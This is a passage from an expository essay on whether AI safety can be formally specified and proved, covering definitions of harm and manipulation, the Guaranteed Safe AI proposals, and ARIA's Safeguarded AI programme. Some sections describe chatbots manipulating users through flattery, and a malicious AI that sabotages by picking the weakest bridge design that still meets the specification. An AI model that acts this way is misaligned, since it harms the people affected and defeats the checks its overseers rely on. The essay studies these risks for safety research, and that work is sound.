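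Ranking treatments by how many patients they harm can also produce a cycle. In an invented example by Sawant and Stensrud, patients have latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one-sixth die and the others stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant infection. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of the patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds.

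The circle arises because this method leaves out the size of each harm and changes the default with every comparison. Richens and colleagues weight harms by size. If the default also stays the same throughout, their formula gives each action a single number, and ranking actions by that number can't produce a circle.

Average utility also avoids the circle, but its ranking of treatments depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud give two utility scales that put the outcomes in the same order. Average utility ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last on one scale, and reverses that ranking on the other.

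### Manipulation

Manipulation is the furthest of these properties from being axiomatized, because researchers don't even agree on what kind of thing to measure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures how far the user's beliefs shift. *CogManip* (2026) instead sorts manipulative behaviour into 15 strategies, such as invoking false authority and encouraging dependence.

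A shift in belief is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but it is a poor way to classify cases. A doctor who honestly explains the dangers of smoking may completely change a patient's mind, while a flatterer who only confirms what someone already thinks causes no shift. Telling them apart requires knowing about the hidden objective.

One could therefore try to define intent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about is the reason for its choice. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed. Suppose a chatbot flatters a customer whose subscription is up for renewal. If it would not have flattered the customer had the renewal been guaranteed, it intended the renewal.

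Defining manipulation by intent makes the question precise, but it may not be the right question. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that an AI system might manipulate people without anyone intending it. Training that rewards long conversations, for example, could produce a flattering chatbot even if neither the company nor the chatbot aimed for that. A definition based on intent would not count the flattery as manipulation, though its effect on customers would be the same.

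### Young's argument that specifications are always incomplete

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of a concept like harm can ever be complete. In this argument, *O* is the true verdict on a case, such as "harmful" or "harmless", and *I* is the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the verdict, in bits, before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that for any external concept that is ambiguous or depends on context, so that *H*(*O*) > 0,

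*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*),

however much data the system has and however well it learns.

The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message can't add information about its source. But this gives only "less than or equal to". Suppose harm consisted of any push above 50 newtons, and half of all pushes were that strong. The verdict would have an entropy of one bit, and a rule based on the exact force would supply the whole bit. A strict inequality requires assuming that some information about the verdict is always lost between the world and the specification. Young derives this assumption from the "externality" of the concept. The assumption is plausible for harm, but it is very close to the conclusion.

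Ambiguity makes the premise stronger and the result less worrying. If people who knew all the facts would still disagree about a case, neither a rule nor a human judge can predict the verdict with certainty.

A specification can also be incomplete but safe. Suppose 10 of 100 possible actions are harmful. One specification forbids 30 actions, including all 10 harmful ones. A second forbids 9 of the harmful ones and nothing else. Young proposes the ratio *I*(*O*; *I*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. The first specification scores about 0.41 and the second about 0.83, although only the second allows a harmful action. The ratio does not distinguish unnecessary caution from missed harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that whether an incomplete specification is unsafe depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

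*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses the more useful question of how much information a safe specification needs. It proves a lower bound on the information about people's true values that a reward function, the score a system tries to maximize, must contain. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. Real values are surely more regular, so they should be easier to specify than the theorem suggests.

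Young proposes hardware limits on an AI system's speed, force and reach that work regardless of what the software does, as a circuit breaker does. This is good advice for robots even if the theorem proves less than it seems to, but it offers little protection against a chatbot, which can do harm without any physical movement.

### Axioms for preferences and votes

Axioms can be useful for questions of value, despite the trouble with harm. In the 1940s John von Neumann, once Hilbert's assistant, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized rational preference between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. A person must be able to rank any two lotteries, and the rankings must not form a circle. If *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* must be exactly as good as *B*. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion must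 not change which is better. A person who meets these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. Like entropy, the utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit.

Under these axioms, a doctor who judges treatments only by whether patients survive must be indifferent between Treatments 1 and 2, because both are the same lottery, with an 80 per cent chance of survival. To prefer Treatment 1, the doctor has to count being killed by a treatment as a different outcome from dying of the disease. That requires knowing what caused each death, which brings back the problem of defining harm.

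In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow found a deeper conflict. He set four conditions for any method of combining members' rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. The method must always produce a ranking without circles, whatever the members think. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how the members rank those two, and no single member may always get their way. Arrow proved that these conditions together rule out every method, unlike the general laws of motion, which excluded almost nothing.

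This matters if, as DeepMind suggests, society is to decide what counts as severe harm. Even a simple majority vote can fail to rank the options consistently. Suppose three people vote on whether delivery robots should have a low, medium or high speed limit. The first ranks them low, medium, high; the second medium, high, low; and the third high, low, medium. Majorities then prefer low to medium, medium to high, and high to low.

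The third voter is unusual, though, because they like the medium limit less than either extreme. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that the circle disappears if every voter has a favourite limit and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle favourite then beats every other limit in a majority vote. We can reasonably expect people to have such preferences about a single number like a speed limit, but the possible definitions of harm don't lie along a line.

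## What proposals for provably safe AI demand, set against the record of physics

Many proposals for provably safe AI require much less than a formal definition of harm. Some require only a computer chip that blocks unapproved programs from running, while others require a model of the human body. Physics and engineering offer good precedents for such a chip, but almost none for a model of the body.

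### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want dangerous machines to carry out an action only if it comes with a proof that it obeys a formal rule. Omohundro has called the basic laws of physics completely understood. He and Tegmark argue that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so an untrusted AI system could write both the program and the proof. People would have to trust only the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code.

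Under this proposal, software comes with a proof of its good behaviour, and hardware runs only software that has one. Secure chips called "provable contracts" check the rules for a device such as a drone before it acts, and higher-level contracts control who may change those rules. Suppose a terrorist group asks an AI system to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and plans to spread the virus with drones. The data centre, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each not work without a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all of them.

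The rules in this example vary widely in difficulty. The rule that a chip runs only signed programs is a statement about bits. But the AI system that designs molecules would need a proof that its designs are safe for humans. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that the highest contract might encode basic human values.

The proposals also rely on physical law to limit what any AI can do. By itself, this limit rules out little that people fear. A delivery robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery can't get more than 3.6 megajoules out of it, however clever its software, but that is enough to bring a 1.5-tonne car to about 250 kilometres per hour. The limit also covers only the robot's own battery. A signal that opens a dam's gates takes almost no energy to send, so conservation of energy limits the damage only if someone has counted every store of energy within the system's reach.

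For the hardware, Tegmark and Omohundro want bounds on the error that engineers make when they treat a physical device as a computation. They suggest formalizing the hierarchy of approximations that physicists use, which is close to what Hilbert asked for in 1900. They also want proof that a device's sensors would detect every physically possible attack in time for the device to erase its cryptographic keys.

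Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that provable safety is the only safe path uses Gödel's completeness theorem. In ordinary logic, a statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This is right for a computer described down to the last bit, because it has finitely many states. For a physical machine, the lack of a proof shows only that some structure satisfies the axioms and violates the property, and that structure may be impossible to build. For example, the general laws of motion don't imply that a parked car stays on the ground, because they don't rule out invented forces that would lift it. A proof may therefore be missing only because the axioms are too weak.

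### Grades of guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows weaker guarantees by grading each of the three parts of its approach. The scale for world models runs from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 (the safety property must hold in every possible world). A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, a probabilistic model that human experts have fully checked is at level 3, and a model proven to be a sound simplification of the basic laws of physics is at level 4.

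Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. A hand-written rule for one limited property is at level 3, and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers go up to level 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is at level 10. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher.

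The paper puts adequate hand-written world models, such as those for aircraft and cars, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous. A car's minimum braking comes from brake tests, and nobody has derived it from basic physics, so level 3 is a better fit.

A single system can combine strong models of its hardware with weaker models of people. For the latter, the paper recommends listing possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Suppose a person near the robot arm can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and the arm takes half a second to stop. The person can cover a metre in that time and the arm another 10 centimetres, so the arm has to start braking when they are 1.1 metres apart, whatever the person's reason for moving. But if the model allows a chatbot's user to do anything after reading an answer, no answer counts as safe, and any tighter limit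 on what users do needs evidence.

Jobst Heitzig defended this kind of worst-case reasoning in a reply to Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. He doubted that probabilities are suitable for describing human behaviour or unique catastrophes. He also pointed out that every model is partly wrong, so it is unclear what the guarantee ensures.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly accounts for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a verified system meets its specification for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a controller that makes ten decisions per second, with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 96 per cent after an hour but only 42 per cent after a day. The paper therefore suggests deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless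 someone verifies it again.

### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its first director, David Dalrymple, who is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, planned a "gatekeeper", a system that would check a powerful AI's proposals against a world model and a specification before anyone acted on them. ARIA planned to fund a language for writing the models and proofs, give £18 million to a machine-learning non-profit, and test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Nine teams were starting on the applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

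In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought the skills the gatekeeper needed would probably arrive without ARIA's money. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. One reason was that powerful AI with dangerous uses had become openly available, which ARIA had hoped might not happen. People can use such AI without going through a gatekeeper, so a gatekeeper can't stop them from misusing it.

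Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme has also moved from power grids towards software, where engineers write most of the rules that the system follows, though ARIA does not say that physical systems proved too hard to model.

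By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The call for proposals, part of its *Safeguarded AI* programme, requires machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team attacks each finished system. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood testers' sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter.

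ARIA's programme has so far produced mostly tools and models. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how the chain works. The company Galois is developing Metron, a set of tests for how well AI systems reason formally about code. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA has not yet announced a physical system that operates under one of its guarantees.

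ARIA's theorists are working on a single language for discrete, continuous, random and uncertain systems. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which underlies most databases. Such a language could catch the mistake of passing the speed at a robot's joint to a model that requires the speed at its fingertip. But like the general axioms of mechanics, a language that can describe any power grid can't rule out a wrong description of one. For subjects such as climate and the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Frege's objection to Hilbert applies here, since a consistent model of an economy need not match any actual economy.

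### Dickson's limitations

Andrew Dickson, whose criticism started the 2024 online discussion in which Omohundro defended such proofs, predicted that they would have five limitations. The first is that they will give guarantees only about rough approximations of the world, and only for short periods. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Missions to Mars have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

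Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. Verifying only a short period can also be enough if a simple backup controller can bring the system to safety. The verifier then needs to show only that the next few steps leave the backup able to do so. For example, a car may be allowed to accelerate only while it can still brake in time.

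Dickson next argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In the discussion, defenders of the approach had retreated to a narrower claim by the end of the dispute about dangerous DNA. Another participant showed that the problem arises even without biology or physics. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never sends a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database somewhere on the internet is much harder. That proof would need a model of every system the program might contact.

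Ammann concedes much of this. She thinks the approach suits areas that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but she doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. Dickson's example of disinformation therefore remains valid, and neither side expects a proof that a chatbot will never mislead anyone.

The third limitation concerns data about the starting state. Dickson notes that Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take over a million petabytes. This is a serious objection to simulating people, but a safe following distance requires only a few measurements and some limits.

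Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time, a doubt the proofs of 2026 have tested. The last limitation is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof, because its wiring might differ from the design or someone might have added a back door. Ammann suggests combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular device. But a signature shows who vouched for a chip without revealing how the chip is wired. Ammann's plan for ARIA lists this as an open problem, so Dickson seems right that such proofs need physical inspections to back them up.

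Omohundro's general answer to the critics was that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. This also answers some objections from logic, such as that of Panigrahy and Sharan (2025). In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, they call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be all three.

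In the simplest case, the system judges whether programs stop. A program can query the system about itself, run forever if the answer is "it stops", and otherwise stop at once. A safe system can't answer "it stops", because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system can work this out, but the system can never give that answer. An engineer can accept this limitation, because a computer that runs only programs with proofs would reject this one.

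### Moving the problem into the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, made a simpler objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. If a proof depends on a world model, the problem remains and "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

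*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers this by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hilbert's proof that geometry is consistent also moved the problem, to whether the theory of real numbers is consistent. That was still progress, because mathematicians had more reason to trust the real numbers than the new systems of geometry.

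Moving a safety problem into a proof's assumptions helps if those assumptions are easier to check. The car-following proof replaces the question of whether a car will ever hit the one in front with questions about brakes and sensors, which engineers know how to test. For a chatbot, the question of whether an answer will hurt someone becomes a question about how people will react to it, which is no easier. Ammann accepts that the problem moves in this way, writing that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Choosing those assumptions requires the kind of threat analysis that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

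Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even small language models, with a few billion parameters, are far too large to verify. This is true, but most of the proposals don't require verifying the model. They check the system's output, as the monitor did for the neural network that had learned to drive badly. This works if someone can state what makes an output acceptable.

### Whether AI came in time

Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but thought modelling and specification were harder problems. Dickson expected major help with these to come only with superintelligence, if at all, and thought that by then it would be too late. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026.

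AI has since gone well beyond that forecast, clearly soon enough to help with the verifier. When Ammann answered the critics, the share of a standard set of formal problems that the best systems could solve had risen from 26 to 63 per cent within a year. In 2026 AI systems settled questions about fluids and quantum fields that had been open for decades, and formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in less than two weeks.

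It is less clear for the other two parts. AI systems can now draft formal models and specifications very quickly, but people still have to judge whether the text means what they intended, and mistakes are common. Some evidence suggests that AI can also help build theories, as GPT-6 Astra did with Craig's proposed definition of the Standard Model on a grid. Dickson was therefore probably too pessimistic about modelling where the obstacle is mathematical.

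The new proofs help little when the obstacle is a missing measurement, because someone still has to test, for example, how a vehicle brakes on ice. Suppose a safety case takes 100 weeks, 40 for the proof and 60 for measurements, models and the specification. If AI reduced the work on the proof to nothing, the case would still take 60 weeks. Software security gains more because most of the relevant facts are in the code, which is a good reason for ARIA to start there.

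### Whether physics is a fair test

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulties of axiomatizing physics because they can build things to satisfy axioms they have chosen, whereas physicists have to find axioms that nature already satisfies. In one long-standard family of digital chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as 1. Every gate puts out less than 0.4 volts or more than 2.4, so up to 0.4 volts of noise can enter between one gate and the next without changing a bit. The next gate restores the voltage, which keeps errors from building up over billions of steps. This links voltages to bits with a usable error bound. Mathematicians still lack such a link between the molecules of the air in a room and its behavior as a fluid.

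Engineers also need limits for particular structures, not a theory of everything. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge builders achieved this by using mechanics and measuring the strength of their materials, and they didn't need to axiomatize the behaviour of steel.

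Progress on axioms has been slow partly because there was little interest in them, since experiments didn't depend on them. Once OpenAI applied its models to open problems in the mathematics of physics, several were solved within months. But even the new results about colliding particles lack the error bounds that matter most for a safety proof.

The possibility that physics will change is a minor concern for safety proofs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who feared that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but for an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second their predictions differ by less than one part in 10¹⁸.

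In other ways the record of physics is too encouraging, because physicists don't face attackers who search for the cases their models leave out. Memory chips store bits as electric charge. If a program reads the same row of cells many thousands of times within a fraction of a second, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip their bits. This attack, called Rowhammer, uses only permitted instructions, and it works because the digital model of the chip doesn't include the leakage. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physics of their hardware.

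A physicist can ignore the improbable exceptions to the theorem about colliding balls because nobody can produce them on purpose, but an attacker can write a program that produces a rare pattern of memory accesses every time. Two sensors that each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times will both miss it once in a million times only if their failures are independent, and the same fog or the same attacker could blind them both.

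Design rules have a similar weakness. Omohundro pointed out in the discussion that the world has about five million bridges, many of them centuries old, and proposed having AI systems prove that their designs follow the engineers' rules. Another participant replied that these rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still bring that about. If 1,000 bridge designs meet the specification, a malicious AI system could pick the weakest, and its choice can carry about ten bits of information. Ammann suggests limiting this freedom by requiring a proof that only one answer meets the specification, so that the system could only give that answer or withhold it.

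People are also harder to average over than molecules. Random fluctuations in the number of molecules in part of a room are tiny, because there are so many molecules and they move almost independently. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of withdrawing their savings today. If they decide independently, about 100 will withdraw and more than 150 is extremely unlikely, but thousands may do so if they have all read the same rumour. People also react to the systems around them. Drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and earlier test records would then no longer apply.

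The record of physics therefore makes safety look harder to axiomatize than it is for devices that engineers design to be predictable, and probably easier than it is for anything that involves an opponent or a crowd. The table compares the main demands with the closest precedents.

| What the proposals need | Closest achievement | Condition on which it held |
|---|---|---|
| World models that soundly simplify basic physics | Derivation of fluid equations from colliding balls | The gas is extremely thin and starts in a random state; there is no error bound for a real room |
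| One language for every kind of system | General axioms for mechanics | Someone supplies the forces and measures the materials |
| Physical limits on what any AI can do | Conservation of energy and momentum | Someone has counted every energy store and outside force |
| Hardware that matches its digital description | Logic gates with voltage margins | Noise stays within the margins and nobody exploits effects outside the model, as Rowhammer does |
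| Software that provably meets its specification | The seL4 operating-system core | The hardware works and the stated assumptions about attackers hold |
| Safe machines among people | Car-following and aircraft-avoidance proofs | Brakes, sensors and other people stay within known limits |
| Detection of faults and tampering | Runtime monitors | The sensors register the change, and it is small enough to correct |
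| A formal definition of harm | The definition of entropy from accessibility | Laboratories can test a yes-or-no question on which everything else rests |
| Fast, reliable proofs | The machine-checked proofs of 2026 | The formal statement means what people intended |
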